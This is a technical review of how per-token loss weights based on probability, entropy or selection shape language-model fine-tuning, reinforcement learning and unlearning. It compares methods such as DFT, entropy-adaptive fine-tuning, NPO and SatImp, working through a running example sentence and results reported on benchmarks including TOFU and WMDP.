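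Some methods use these scores to train mostly on tokens the model already rates as likely, because their designers regard unlikely tokens as noise or as a cause of forgetting. Others train mostly on tokens where the model is uncertain, since it has little left to learn from tokens where its prediction is already settled.

### Weighting by probability

Dynamic Fine-Tuning (DFT) multiplies each token's loss by the token's own probability. Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalization of SFT*, arrived at this weight by comparing fine-tuning with reinforcement learning. Suppose a model samples the next word from its own predictions and receives a reward of 1 for the right word and 0 for any other. It picks the right word with probability p, so the average gradient is p · ∇log p, where ∇ stands for the gradient with respect to the model's parameters. Ordinary fine-tuning always supplies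 the right word, so its gradient is ∇log p, without the factor p. It is therefore equivalent to reinforcement learning with a reward of 1/p:

p · (1/p) · ∇log p = ∇log p.

This implicit reward is 1.08 for "was" at p = 0.93 and 50 for "Oslo" at p = 0.02. Wu, Zhou and colleagues argue that such lopsided rewards make training unstable and lead the model to overfit unlikely tokens. Multiplying each token's loss by p cancels the 1/p factor. The gradient computation treats this weight as a constant.

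The derivation shows how the two kinds of training differ, but it does not show that ordinary fine-tuning is at fault. Even when the reward is 50, the size of the gradient on the correct logit is 1 − p, which never exceeds 1, so the case for DFT depends on experiments.

Under DFT the push becomes p(1 − p), which is largest at p = 0.5 and falls towards zero on both sides. In the example sentence, before training, this gives:

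| Token | p | Ordinary push, 1 − p | DFT push, p(1 − p) |
|---|---|---|---|
| was | 0.93 | 0.07 | 0.065 |
| born | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.106 |
| in | 0.97 | 0.03 | 0.029 |
| Oslo | 0.02 | 0.98 | 0.020 |
| Sum | | 1.20 | 0.219 |

The new fact now gets the smallest push, with its share of the total down from 82% to 9%, while "born" gets more than five times as much. A higher learning rate would make all four pushes larger without changing their proportions. If something else first raised the probability of "Oslo" to 0.10, its push would grow to 0.09, and at 0.50 it would reach 0.25. DFT therefore strengthens tokens the model already considers fairly likely, but is very slow to start raising the probability of tokens it considers very unlikely.

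For mathematics, Wu, Zhou and colleagues trained five models on 100,000 worked solutions and averaged each model's accuracy over five benchmarks. DFT beat ordinary fine-tuning on all five models. *Entropy-Adaptive Fine-Tuning* (Diao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) later tested DFT as a baseline on three other models, with partly different benchmarks. DFT did worse than ordinary fine-tuning on all three.

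| Study | Model | Before | Ordinary | DFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wu, Zhou and colleagues | Llama-3.2-3B | 1.2 | 3.2 | 4.7 |
| | Llama-3.1-8B | 1.0 | 6.3 | 11.0 |
| | DeepSeekMath-7B | 2.6 | 9.8 | 18.2 |
| | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 15.9 | 18.0 | 31.6 |
| | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 21.3 | 23.6 | 37.2 |
| Diao and colleagues | GLM4-9B-0414 | 34.5 | 40.1 | 36.4 |
| | Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 68.3 | 69.4 | 63.5 |
| | Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 43.8 | 66.5 | 55.3 |

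The models and training data may explain part of the difference. Wu, Zhou and colleagues used base models, which had not yet learned to follow instructions, and some of the gain probably came from getting them to apply mathematics they already knew. The models in the later study already followed instructions well. Its training answers also came from a much larger model, and the researchers kept only correct ones, so an unlikely token was more often worth learning.

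DFT failed on factual questions in the way the example suggests. Wu, Zhou and colleagues trained a model on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries with answers in Wikipedia. Ordinary fine-tuning raised accuracy from 31.24% to 36.62%, while DFT lowered it to 30.14%. They conclude that ordinary fine-tuning is still better for teaching facts.

Unlikely tokens can also be arbitrary choices of wording. After DFT training on mathematics, the tokens with the lowest probabilities were mostly function words and punctuation, such as "the", "let" and commas. A worked solution can open with "Let" or "Denote", and a model that gives most of the probability to one will give little to the other. Most of what DFT ignores in such a text is arbitrary wording, but in a biography it ignores the birthplace, because a token's probability doesn't show whether the token is a fact or a choice of wording.

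### Masking unlikely tokens to limit forgetting

Fine-tuning a model on one task often makes it worse at others, which is called catastrophic forgetting. Wu, Tam and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Forgetting in LLM Fine-Tuning via Low-Perplexity Token Learning*, found that models forget less when trained on their own answers than when trained on human ones. A model's own answers are more predictable to it, which means they have lower perplexity. On MBPP, a set of short Python tasks, Llama 3 8B's average perplexity was 4.83 on the human solutions and 1.16 on its own.

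The researchers tested whether the surprising tokens cause the forgetting by keeping the human answers and masking every token with a perplexity above 2.5. The perplexity of a single token is 1/p, so the mask covers tokens with p below 0.4, which are about 20% to 24% of the total. It would cover "Oslo" but not the three fluency tokens, and it would stay on "Oslo" throughout training because the method scores the tokens only once, before training starts.

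The mask almost eliminated forgetting. After ordinary fine-tuning on MBPP, Llama 3 8B lost an average of 34.7% of its score on other tasks, and Gemma 2 2B lost 38.2%. With the mask, Llama lost 0.2% and Gemma gained 0.4%. But the ordinary runs are a poor baseline, since they also made both models worse at MBPP itself. When ordinary fine-tuning used a learning rate 200 times lower, Llama lost only 1.6% on other tasks and its MBPP score improved slightly.

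Some of the protection comes from the masked models learning less. The norm of the change in Llama's weights was 0.55 with the mask and 17.75 without it, and Gemma's MBPP score did not improve with the mask.

The choice of tokens also seems to matter. Gemma lost 8.6% on other tasks when the mask covered a random quarter of the tokens, and nothing when it covered the most surprising quarter. Regularisation, which restrains changes to the weights, protected performance on other tasks less well than masking the most surprising tokens. In one run that trained on all tokens, it kept the change in Llama's weights to about the same size as the mask did, but the model still lost about 11% on other tasks.

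### Separating uncertainty from conflict

A model can give a token low probability because it is uncertain what comes next or because it is confident in a different token. Suppose a model gives "Oslo" a probability of 0.02 and divides the remaining 0.98 evenly among nineteen other cities. The entropy is 2.98, almost the maximum for twenty items. If another model gives "Bergen" 0.95, "Oslo" 0.02 and a third city 0.03, the entropy is 0.23. The loss on "Oslo" is 3.91 in both cases, so DFT and perplexity masks don't distinguish between them.

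Diao and colleagues call the second case a confident conflict and regard it as the main cause of forgetting. Their method, entropy-adaptive fine-tuning, multiplies each token's loss by the entropy of the model's twenty most likely tokens, divided by log 20. "Oslo" gets a weight of almost 1 when the model is uncertain and 0.08 when it is confident. Fluency tokens get low weights in both cases, because a well-predicted word leaves little probability for other words. For example, "was" has a probability of 0.93, so its weight can't exceed 0.15. When the model is uncertain, "Oslo" gets more than 95% of the total push, compared with 9% under DFT.

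Diao and colleagues attribute the damage to the very large gradients that confident conflicts produce. At the output layer, however, the confident model's gradient is only about 36% longer than the uncertain model's, and the push on "Oslo" is 0.98 for both. The models differ more in where the downward push falls. It spreads over nineteen cities in the uncertain model, but in the confident model almost all of it lands on "Bergen", an established prediction that other knowledge may depend on.

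In a pilot experiment, Diao and colleagues masked tokens that were in the lowest 15% for both entropy and probability, and forgetting nearly disappeared. They also tested the entropy weights on three models trained on mathematics. Ordinary fine-tuning reduced the average over three general benchmarks by 4.6, 3.2 and 6.0 points, compared with 1.0, 1.1 and 3.9 for entropy weighting. Mathematics scores stayed within a point of those from ordinary fine-tuning.

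The 32-billion-parameter model gives the best evidence that models can still learn with entropy weighting. Its mathematics score rose from 43.8% to 65.5% with entropy weighting, compared with 66.5% with ordinary training. Ordinary training added only about one point in mathematics for Qwen3-4B-Instruct and one in medicine for Qwen3-4B-Thinking, so matching those gains is only weak evidence that entropy weighting allows learning.

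Removing tokens the model was confident about altogether did worse. When a mask dropped the 15% of tokens with the lowest entropy, whether or not the model had predicted them correctly, the smallest model scored 65.6% in mathematics, down from 68.3% before training. This suggests that some tokens the model is confident about still matter for learning.

Entropy weighting also protects confident mistakes. Diao and colleagues advise against using it to correct outdated facts, because when the model confidently predicts the old answer, the method gives the new one little weight. If a model confidently but wrongly predicts that Mara Veld was born in Bergen, a method designed to prevent forgetting will also slow the correction.

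Newer methods differ in how they handle these conflicts. RankTuner, described in Yu and colleagues' survey, gives extra weight to tokens with low probability and low entropy, which entropy-adaptive fine-tuning suppresses. Whether to learn such a token depends on whether the text or the model is right, which can't be determined from probability or entropy.

The survey lists other combinations. ProFit trains only on likely tokens, while SED-SFT chooses uncertain positions with several plausible continuations. DEFT uses entropy to move from exploring uncertain predictions to sharpening confident ones. TALR weights each token in proportion to exp(−ℓ/τ), where ℓ is the token's loss and τ is the median loss in the batch. Since ℓ is −log p, this equals p raised to the power 1/τ, so TALR is also a form of probability weighting. It favors likely tokens more strongly as training lowers the median loss,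 and at a median of 0.5 the weight is proportional to p². Yu and colleagues conclude that probability or loss alone can hardly distinguish a difficult reasoning step from noise.

### High-entropy tokens in reinforcement learning

The best-known rule in reinforcement learning favours tokens the model is uncertain about. In *Beyond the 80/20 Rule*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025) had Qwen3-8B write over a million tokens of reasoning on competition problems. About half the tokens had an entropy below 0.01, and a fifth were above 0.672. Words with high average entropy included "however", "thus" and "suppose", which often begin a new step or change the direction of the reasoning. Those with low entropy were mostly word endings, pieces of code and parts of formulas. Wang and colleagues call the uncertain positions forks.

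They tested this interpretation by changing the sampling temperature, which controls how often a model picks less likely tokens. Lowering it at the forks hurt accuracy more than lowering it elsewhere. Raising it at the forks worked much better than raising it elsewhere, since raising it elsewhere could turn the output into nonsense.

The researchers trained on problems whose answers a program can check. They kept the reinforcement learning loss on the 20% of tokens with the highest entropy in each batch and masked the rest. They divided the summed loss by the total number of tokens, including masked ones, so the mask did not enlarge the training steps. The table gives average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks and average answer length in tokens.

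| Model | Accuracy, all tokens | Accuracy, top 20% | Length, all tokens | Length, top 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 53.7 | 54.2 | 4,022 | 5,508 |
| Qwen3-14B | 61.4 | 64.4 | 4,752 | 7,628 |
| Qwen3-32B | 66.6 | 70.7 | 5,849 | 7,227 |

The largest gains were on AIME, an American competition, where the 32-billion-parameter model improved by 7.7 points on the 2024 problems and 11.0 on the 2025 problems. Training the smallest model on the other 80% of tokens worked much worse than training it on all tokens. The exact share of tokens selected mattered less, since 10% and 50% gave the smallest model about the same result as 20%.

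These results show that most of the tokens are dispensable, but the reason for the gain is uncertain. Answers became longer for every model, by 61% for the middle one, and longer reasoning may raise accuracy. Wang and colleagues suggest that the mask preserves exploration, since overall entropy during training was higher when they kept 20% of tokens than when they kept 10%, 50% or all of them. They also tried Llama-3.1-8B, which first needed fine-tuning on answers from a larger model. The mask helped there too, but Wang and colleagues call this result less convincing because the scores were so low.

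*Entropy Is Not Enough* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared training on the 20% of tokens with the highest entropy against training on a random 20%, a test missing from *Beyond the 80/20 Rule*. It used Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that reads both text and images, and ran each method three times on written mathematics. Average accuracy on AIME 2024 was 21.4% with the highest-entropy tokens, 16.4% with random tokens and 20.0% with all tokens. Choosing by entropy clearly beat choosing at random, but its advantage over using all tokens is less secure because results from individual runs overlapped.

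On problems with images, the advantage disappeared. The averages over five benchmarks were 56.2% with the top 20% of tokens by entropy, 56.0% with a random 20% and 56.5% with all tokens. Jin and colleagues found the reason by adding noise to the image and measuring how much each prediction changed. The 20% of tokens with the highest entropy included only 59% of the 20% whose predictions changed most. A clear image often determines the next word, so a token that describes the image can have low entropy and still be essential. Combining entropy with this sensitivity to the image improved the results.

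*What Broke & Why* compares a model before and after reinforcement learning at 2,048 positions in mathematical answers, and the half with higher entropy accounts for 99.8% of the change. This supports the idea of forks, but much of the result follows from the softmax function. When one token has nearly all the probability, even a noticeable change in the logits barely changes the prediction. Such tokens also produce small gradients, which may be why masking them made so little difference to the smallest Qwen model.

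*Where Hindsight Credit Can Reside* (2026) gives another reason to focus on uncertain positions. Low-entropy tokens had almost the same distribution in successful and failed attempts, so they help little in identifying what went wrong. High-entropy tokens came more often from failed attempts than from successful ones. High entropy therefore partly reflects a struggling model, and not only a useful choice between approaches. *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026) also finds higher entropy in failed attempts and concludes that the overall level does not reliably indicate how well a model reasons. *What Does Chain-of-Thought Entropy Measure?* (2026) cites other researchers' warning that most high-entropy tokens aren't planning tokens.

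There is a similar dispute within reinforcement learning about unlikely tokens. Some researchers favour uncertain positions, while others reduce the weight of unlikely tokens because these can dominate and destabilise the updates, although the two groups of tokens overlap. Lv, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Which Tokens Matter?*, combine both concerns in one index,

RSI = 1 + log p / H.

The index averages zero over tokens drawn from the model's own prediction. It is close to 1 for most tokens, because they are predictable, and strongly negative for a token far less likely than expected from the prediction's entropy. "Oslo" scores −0.3 with the model that is unsure of the city and about −16 with the one confident of Bergen. Lv and colleagues train only on tokens whose index lies in a range around zero. This improved accuracy by 2 to 3 points over training on all tokens for three sizes of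 Qwen2.5, and also beat the 80/20 rule.

### Whether the base model's capability decides

Li, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Log Likelihood*, propose that the right direction depends on how well the base model already knows the domain. They study a family of losses that runs from ordinary fine-tuning to DFT and beyond:

f(p) = (1 − p^α) / α.

The loss (1 − p^α)/α, where p is the model's probability for the correct token, approaches −log p as α approaches 0. At α = 1 it is 1 − p, which has the same gradient as DFT. The size of the gradient on the correct token's logit is p^α(1 − p), which peaks at p = α/(α + 1), so a larger α shifts the emphasis towards tokens the model already predicts well.

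Li and colleagues compared the losses in three domains, using the average probability the model assigned to the training tokens before fine-tuning as a rough measure of prior knowledge. This average was about 0.8 for mathematics, 0.5 for medical reasoning, and 0.01 for puzzles about words drawn as patterns of characters.

In mathematics, α = 1 beat ordinary fine-tuning on all four models, scoring 36.5% against 22.7% for Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Keeping the ordinary loss but masking tokens with p below 0.2 did slightly better, at 38.2%, so the damage seems to come from the unlikely tokens. In medicine, the difference was under two points for every model.

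The order reversed on the puzzles, where Qwen2.5-7B solved 35.2% after ordinary fine-tuning and none with α = 1. The other three models solved almost none either way, but their answers were closer to the correct ones after ordinary fine-tuning. With α = 1, all four models' answers were further from correct than before training, so slower learning alone can't explain the result.

The strongest support comes from experiments that changed only the size of the model. In mathematics, the advantage of α = 1 grew as Qwen2.5 went from 3 to 32 billion parameters. On general instructions, the results favoured the ordinary loss at 3 billion parameters and shifted towards α = 1 at 14 billion. Li and colleagues also prove that the ranking of the losses reverses between weak and strong models, but the theorem covers only the first instant of training in a simplified setting, where a weak model gives every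 vocabulary item the same probability.

One experiment suggests that the mathematics gains came from training the model to use skills it already had. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B improved most when it trained only on the 10% of tokens it already predicted best, and those tokens are unlikely to have taught it new mathematics. The other tokens probably interfered. The failure of DFT on Natural Questions fits this explanation, since a model can't recall a fact it never learned.

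The explanation fits the results from Diao and colleagues less well. Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct was already capable in mathematics, yet it scored 11 points lower after DFT than after ordinary fine-tuning. Ordinary fine-tuning raised its AIME 2024 score from 22.2% to 53.3%, so the training answers evidently contained much that it had not mastered. The outcome may depend on how much the training texts add to the model's knowledge, which a general label such as "strong in mathematics" does not capture. Li and colleagues acknowledge that probability is an imperfect measure of capability, especially when a model is confidently wrong.

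The fine-tuning and reinforcement learning rules also conflict less than they seem to. DFT pushes hardest at p = 0.5, where the entropy is at least log 2 (0.69), just above the 0.672 cutoff for the highest-entropy fifth of tokens in Qwen3-8B. Both rules therefore favour choices between a few plausible continuations and give little weight to words that are almost certain. They differ on a token like "Oslo" when the model spreads its probability over many cities. An entropy mask would keep that position, but reinforcement learning could use it only when the model sampled "Oslo", about twice in a hundred attempts. Averaged over attempts, the push is p(1 − p), as in DFT.

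Choosing one loss for a whole domain is too coarse for new facts. The four scored words in "Mara Veld was born in Oslo" have an average probability of 0.70, not far below the 0.76 that Li and colleagues measured for Llama-3.1-8B on mathematics. The average is high because the model predicts ordinary English well, and it would be almost as high for any sentence that states a new fact in familiar words. Choosing the loss by this average would treat the fact as already well learned, and the recommended loss would be the one that does least to raise the probability of "Oslo".

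## Token weights in unlearning losses

Suppose a model has memorised "Mara Veld was born in Oslo" and gives "Oslo" a probability of 0.85. Unlearning must lower that probability without damaging the model's English or its knowledge of other people. Token weights can reduce a token's contribution to the training update once the model has forgotten that token, and they can concentrate the update on the words that state the fact. Most published weighting schemes do only one of these well.

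### Forget sets, retain sets and tests

The forget set holds the texts whose content a developer wants to remove, and the retain set holds texts on which the model must perform as well as before. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, want the unlearned model to behave like a model retrained without the forget set. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Unlearning Objectives*, aim instead to erase as much of the forget set's content as possible. The two aims conflict for "Oslo". A model that has never read about Mara Veld gives it a probability of about 0.02, so lowering it to 0.001 goes too far for Zhang and colleagues but not for Wang and colleagues.

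Retraining a large model takes a lot of compute, but it is practical on a small benchmark. Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024) built one such benchmark, *TOFU*, by having GPT-4 write 20 questions and answers about each of 200 invented authors, covering details such as birthplace, birth year and parents' professions. Researchers fine-tune a model on all 4,000 pairs, then try to remove what it learned about 2, 10 or 20 authors (the 1%, 5% and 10% splits). Because the authors don't exist, the model can't have learned about them elsewhere. *Grokked Models are Better Unlearners* (2025) calls TOFU the de facto testbed for language-model unlearning.

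TOFU measures removal by forget quality, which is based on a truth ratio for each question. This ratio is the average probability of five false answers divided by the probability of a paraphrased correct one, all adjusted for length. Forget quality is the p-value of a statistical test that compares the unlearned and retrained models' truth ratios on the forget set. Researchers usually count a value above 0.05 as success. Model utility measures what remains by averaging word overlap, truth ratio and the probability of correct answers over the retained authors, real authors and general facts.

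A p-value above 0.05 only means that the test found no difference, and the 1% split has just 40 questions. *Forget What Matters, Keep the Rest* (Koh, Baek and colleagues, 2026) reports that a 1-billion-parameter model, before any unlearning, had a p-value of about 0.001 on the 1% split and 10⁻²¹ on the 10% split. The 10% split is therefore much harder to pass by chance.

Two other benchmarks use real knowledge. WMDP, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, has 3,668 multiple-choice questions on hazardous biology, cybersecurity and chemistry. Ideally, unlearning lowers accuracy on these questions to the 25% expected from guessing and leaves accuracy on MMLU unchanged. RWKU tests whether a model can forget public figures it learned about in pretraining, and also checks the model's reasoning, factual accuracy and fluency.

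Early evaluations often used ROUGE, which counts the words that a model's answer shares with the original. Low overlap can mean that the model has forgotten the fact, but also that it no longer writes sensible text. *Reversing the Forget-Retain Objectives* (2024) found that several methods had much lower ROUGE scores on forgotten authors than a retrained model did, because their answers were mostly nonsense. A model can also score low because it has lost the memorised wording, yet still give the fact when someone rephrases the question. *Learning What to Forget* (Yüce, Nikolaou and Flammarion, 2026) therefore uses another language model to judge the meaning of answers to paraphrased questions, and counts the worst case for each fact.

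### Why gradient ascent doesn't stop

The simplest unlearning method, gradient ascent, reverses the sign of the ordinary loss. On a forget-set text, training minimises

L = log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log pₙ.

This sum has no minimum, because log p falls without limit as p approaches zero. Like any bare penalty, it lowers the correct token's logit in proportion to 1 − p. The push against "Oslo" therefore grows from 0.15 at the memorised probability of 0.85 to 0.999 at a probability of 0.001, when the model has already forgotten the answer.

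The problem is that a token's gradient at the output layer does not fade as the token is forgotten, but levels off at 1. Zhang and colleagues show in a simple classifier that examples the model has already forgotten keep producing gradients of constant size, which move the parameters away at a steady rate. Wang and colleagues explain the problem by writing the gradient as (1/p)∇p, in which 1/p becomes very large for forgotten tokens, but at the output layer ∇p contains a factor of p that cancels 1/p.

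Training damages the model's grammar as well as its knowledge of the fact. At the start, "Oslo" receives 47% of the total push on the four words. If training drove all four probabilities down to 0.001, the total would grow from 0.32 to about 4, and three quarters of it would fall on "was", "born" and "in".

Zhang and colleagues observed this collapse on TOFU. Utility fell quickly to zero and the model produced gibberish. On the 1% split, forget quality peaked at the sixth training step and then dropped, because the model no longer resembled a retrained model, which answers fluently. Stopping at the peak would help, but the peak came at a different point in each task, and finding it by forget quality requires a retrained model.

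A common remedy is to add an ordinary loss on the retain set, giving L_retain + λL_forget, where λ sets the strength of unlearning. This isn't always enough to preserve utility. When Wang and colleagues added a penalty for changing the model's predictions on retained text, gradient ascent still reduced utility to zero on the 5% and 10% splits for both models they tested.

### Weights that fade as the model forgets

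Zhang and colleagues' alternative, negative preference optimisation (NPO), adapts DPO to data that contain only rejected answers. If P is the probability of the whole answer under the model in training, and P_ref its probability before unlearning, the loss is

(2/β) log(1 + (P / P_ref)^β).

*Not All Tokens Are Meant to Be Forgotten* (2025) points out that this loss has a lower bound for any finite β. Its gradient equals the gradient of gradient ascent multiplied by

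W = 2P^β / (P^β + P_ref^β).

The weight W starts at 1 and approaches 0 as the answer becomes much less likely than it was at the start. A smaller β makes the weight fall more slowly, and as β → 0 the method becomes gradient ascent.

Wang and colleagues propose weighted gradient ascent, which multiplies each token's loss by p^α. The push becomes p^α(1 − p), as in the fine-tuning losses that Li and colleagues studied, but with the opposite sign. At α = 1, the method is DFT with the sign reversed. The small weight on unlikely tokens makes DFT slow to teach an unlikely fact, but it is useful in unlearning because a fact the model has already forgotten gets little further push.

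The table shows the push against "Oslo" as its probability falls and the other words stay as they were.

| p of "Oslo" | Gradient ascent | NPO, β = 0.5 | Weight p | Weight p⁵ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.13 | 0.067 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.43 | 0.25 | 0.016 |
| 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.46 | 0.09 | 0.00001 |
| 0.02 | 0.98 | 0.26 | 0.02 | nearly 0 |
| 0.001 | 0.999 | 0.07 | 0.001 | nearly 0 |

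NPO keeps lowering a token's probability well below 0.02, the level for a model that never learned the fact, though its gradient keeps shrinking. The weight p⁵, which Wang and colleagues used for the smaller splits, gets close to zero long before the probability falls that far. Because Adam rescales the update, a small gradient doesn't necessarily produce a small step. The token's effect depends on how its gradient compares with those from the retain loss and from tokens the model still remembers.

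Zhang and colleagues prove that, in logistic regression, gradient ascent moves the parameters away from their starting point in proportion to the number of steps, while NPO moves them only in proportion to the logarithm of that number. On TOFU's 10% split, NPO with a retain loss was the only method they tested that achieved a forget quality above 0.05 while keeping utility high.

Raising the weight of the retain loss from 0 to 2 improved forget quality as well as utility, but forget quality was worse again at a weight of 5. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the retain loss preserves the form of the answers while NPO removes the facts. This would bring the model closer to a retrained one, which answers in the same style but gets the details wrong.

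NPO gives all tokens in an answer one shared weight, W, which is a weakness when answers are long. If forty common words each fall in probability from 0.95 to 0.80, W drops to 0.06 at β = 0.5, about the same as if "Oslo" alone had fallen to 0.001. The unlearning gradient can therefore shrink before the model has forgotten the fact.

Wang and colleagues avoided this by computing the NPO weight separately for each token. They measured extraction strength, which is high when a model given only a small part of an answer can reproduce the rest word for word. On the 5% split with Llama-2-7B, per-token weighting raised extraction strength on the retain set from 0.17 to 0.50 and lowered it on the forget set from 0.08 to 0.02. The per-token method also used a different value of β, so the weighting may not account for the whole gain.

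### Saturation doesn't identify the fact

Saturation weights decrease as a token's probability decreases. The simplest is the probability p itself, which gives the words of the memorised sentence weights of 0.95 for "was", 0.90 for "born", 0.98 for "in" and 0.85 for "Oslo". The weight limits how far the update goes, but it doesn't identify the fact, since "Oslo" has the lowest weight of the four.

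Yang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Criteria of Loss Reweighting to Enhance LLM Unlearning*, looked for a weight that would do both. They labelled the important words in TOFU answers by hand and found that these tended to be less likely than the other words of the same answer. This suggested 1 − p as a substitute for the labels. Their method, SatImp, multiplies the substitute by a saturation weight:

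w = p^β₁ · (1 − p)^β₂, with β₁ = 5 and β₂ = 1.

Koh and colleagues write the weight as p^α(1 − p^α), but the peak they give for α = 5, at p = 5/6, is the peak of p^α(1 − p).

| Token | Weight p | Weight p⁵ | SatImp |
|---|---|---|---|
| was | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.039 |
| born | 0.90 | 0.59 | 0.059 |
| in | 0.98 | 0.90 | 0.018 |
| Oslo | 0.85 | 0.44 | 0.067 |
| Share of the push on "Oslo" | 45% | 36% | 55% |

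SatImp gives "Oslo" the largest weight, which raises the word's share of the unlearning update above the 47% it gets under gradient ascent. This result depends on how well the model has memorised the fact. If the model had given "Oslo" a probability of 0.97, the word's SatImp weight would be 0.026, less than the weights of "was" and "born".

In the tests by Yang and colleagues, most of the improvement over gradient ascent came from saturation. On the 10% split with Llama-2-7B, extraction strength on the retain set fell from 0.85 before unlearning to 0.21 with gradient ascent, 0.64 with NPO, 0.65 with weighted gradient ascent and 0.67 with SatImp. On the forget set, it fell from 0.86 to 0.10 with NPO and to 0.015 or less with the other three methods. NPO's retain-set figure depends heavily on the set-up, since Wang and colleagues measured only 0.13 for the same model and split with a different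 retain term and other settings.

WMDP was much harder. Before unlearning, the model in Yang and colleagues' test scored 64.6% on the biology questions and 58.5% on MMLU. SatImp lowered the biology score to 24.7%, the level of guessing, but also lowered MMLU to 32.0%. Weighted gradient ascent left MMLU at 29.6%, and plain gradient ascent left it at 24.7%. NPO kept MMLU at 56.1% but left biology at 52.6%. With SatImp, the model lost about four fifths of its advantage over guessing on MMLU, although Yang and colleagues call the method's performance exceptional. These runs used no retain text, which probably made the damage worse.

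### Changing representations instead of probabilities

Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) changes the vectors that the network computes at a middle layer while reading a forget-set text, rather than penalising any token's probability. Training moves these vectors towards c·u, where u is a fixed random vector and c a constant, by minimising the average squared distance over all positions. Later layers then receive vectors that carry little information about the text. A further loss term keeps the vectors for retain-set texts close to their original values.

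RMU's loss is at its minimum when the vectors reach the target, so RMU has an end point, which gradient ascent lacks. RMU treats all positions alike, whether they hold a fact or a comma. Wang and colleagues found that RMU was very sensitive to the choice of layer and c, and it usually did worse than NPO in their comparison.

Yüce and colleagues got a very different result when they automatically searched for good settings for every method. Their overall score is the percentage drop in the judged score on forgotten facts minus the percentage drop on retained facts. On TOFU's 10% split with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, RMU scored 85.9, SatImp 75.6, weighted gradient ascent 62.1, NPO 43.0, and gradient ascent with a retain loss 22.4. RMU's result shows that a method can do well on this benchmark without choosing tokens. Poor settings may explain some of the weak results for older methods.

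### Selecting tokens with other models or a parser

Methods that select tokens try to locate the fact to be unlearned directly. An early attempt, Ronen Eldan and Mark Russinovich's *Who's Harry Potter?* (2023), aimed to remove the contents of the novels from a model. Yüce and colleagues class it among the methods that locate specific content by comparing two models. Eldan and Russinovich then trained the model on plausible replacements for that content, using an ordinary loss instead of a penalty. Maini and colleagues note that later work found some information about Harry Potter remained.

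*Not Every Token Needs Forgetting* (Wan, Ramakrishna et al., 2025) introduces Selective Unlearning, which also compares two models, an assistant model trained on all the data and another trained on the retain set alone. The method selects tokens whose probabilities under the two models differ by more than a threshold, then applies gradient ascent to those tokens and an ordinary loss to the retain set. The comparison resembles excess loss, but it uses the difference between the two probabilities rather than their ratio.

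Suppose the assistants give the words of the example their memorised and unmemorised probabilities. "Oslo" then scores 0.83, and every other word scores at most 0.02. The threshold of 0.8 that Wan and colleagues chose for news articles would select only "Oslo", while the 0.9 they used for TOFU would select nothing. The method also penalises the two tokens on either side of each selected one, to remove whole phrases. With the 0.8 threshold, it would therefore also penalise "born" and "in", leaving out only "was".

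Wan and colleagues tested two kinds of assistant: a pair of fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter models, and simple tables of word-sequence frequencies that took up about 20 megabytes. The fairest comparison is with gradient ascent plus a retain loss, which is the same method without token selection. The table gives truth scores on TOFU, where higher is better.

| Method | Retained authors | World facts | Real authors |
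|---|---|---|---|
| No selection | 0.39 | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| Selection by frequency tables | 0.44 | 0.62 | 0.72 |
| Selection by language models | 0.48 | 0.57 | 0.67 |

Selection preserved more knowledge of the retained authors, whose answers were part of training, but less knowledge of the real world, which was not. On a benchmark of BBC news articles, selection raised the score for retained knowledge only from 0.17 to 0.19 or 0.20, compared with 0.55 before unlearning. Accuracy on MMLU after unlearning the articles was at best 26%, about the level of guessing. Leaving common words out of the penalty did not keep these models fluent. In the printed examples of questions about forgotten authors, the model unlearned with frequency tables replied with a string of repeated letters, and the one unlearned with language models replied with two characters or nothing.

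A parser can select tokens without a second model. Dong and colleagues (2025) did this in FUNDIAL, which Koh and colleagues describe as a variant of an earlier method, UNDIAL. UNDIAL trains a model to match a copy of its own predictions, altered to give memorised tokens less probability. FUNDIAL applies this only to nouns or named entities, which a standard language-processing tool marks in advance. In "was born in Oslo", it would select only "Oslo", the word that gives the birthplace.

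Noun masks work less well when the answer repeats the question, as TOFU answers often do. One answer begins "Carmen Montenegro's parents both had respectable professions" before stating what the professions were. A noun mask penalises the jobs, but also the name, "parents" and "professions", which the question already supplied. A language model can use the context when it labels words, and *Not All Tokens Are Meant to Be Forgotten* sorts them into unwanted and general ones, according to *Unlearning What Matters* (Wu and Zhou, 2026). Labelling with a language model can be costly and may expose private text to another system.

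### Entropy-guided weighting

Koh and colleagues use the model's own uncertainty to find the facts. They expect a function word to have few alternatives, while a name or place could be replaced by many others. In an answer of n tokens, the weight of token i is

wᵢ = nHᵢ / (H₁ + … + Hₙ),

where H is the entropy of the model's prediction at that position. The weights add up to n, so the method redistributes the penalty without changing the total weight.

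Entropy can separate two tokens that have the same probability p. It is lowest when a single rival takes all the remaining probability and highest when the rest of the vocabulary V shares it evenly:

H_min = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p),

H_max = H_min + (1 − p) log(|V| − 1).

When p is 0.85 and the vocabulary has 128,000 items, the entropy at "Oslo" can range from 0.42 to 2.19. Suppose the remaining 0.15 is spread evenly over nineteen other cities, and each of the other three words has a single alternative. "Oslo" then gets a weight of 2.33, "born" 0.87, "was" 0.53 and "in" 0.26. About 74% of the push falls on "Oslo", more than with any of the saturation weights.

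The bounds also show where the method must fail, because the gap between them shrinks as p approaches 1. If the model had memorised "Oslo" with probability 0.99, the entropy there would be at most 0.17, while the entropy at "was", with probability 0.95, would be at least 0.20. The method would then give the fact less weight than the verb, however many other cities shared the remaining probability.

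Language models often assign high probabilities to memorised facts. Koh and colleagues found that, before unlearning, the hand-labelled words had an average probability of 0.957 in the 1-billion-parameter model and 0.985 in the 3-billion-parameter model. Wu and Zhou, whose TokenUnlearn method combines entropy with a second signal, also warn that a model may predict deeply memorised facts with low entropy.

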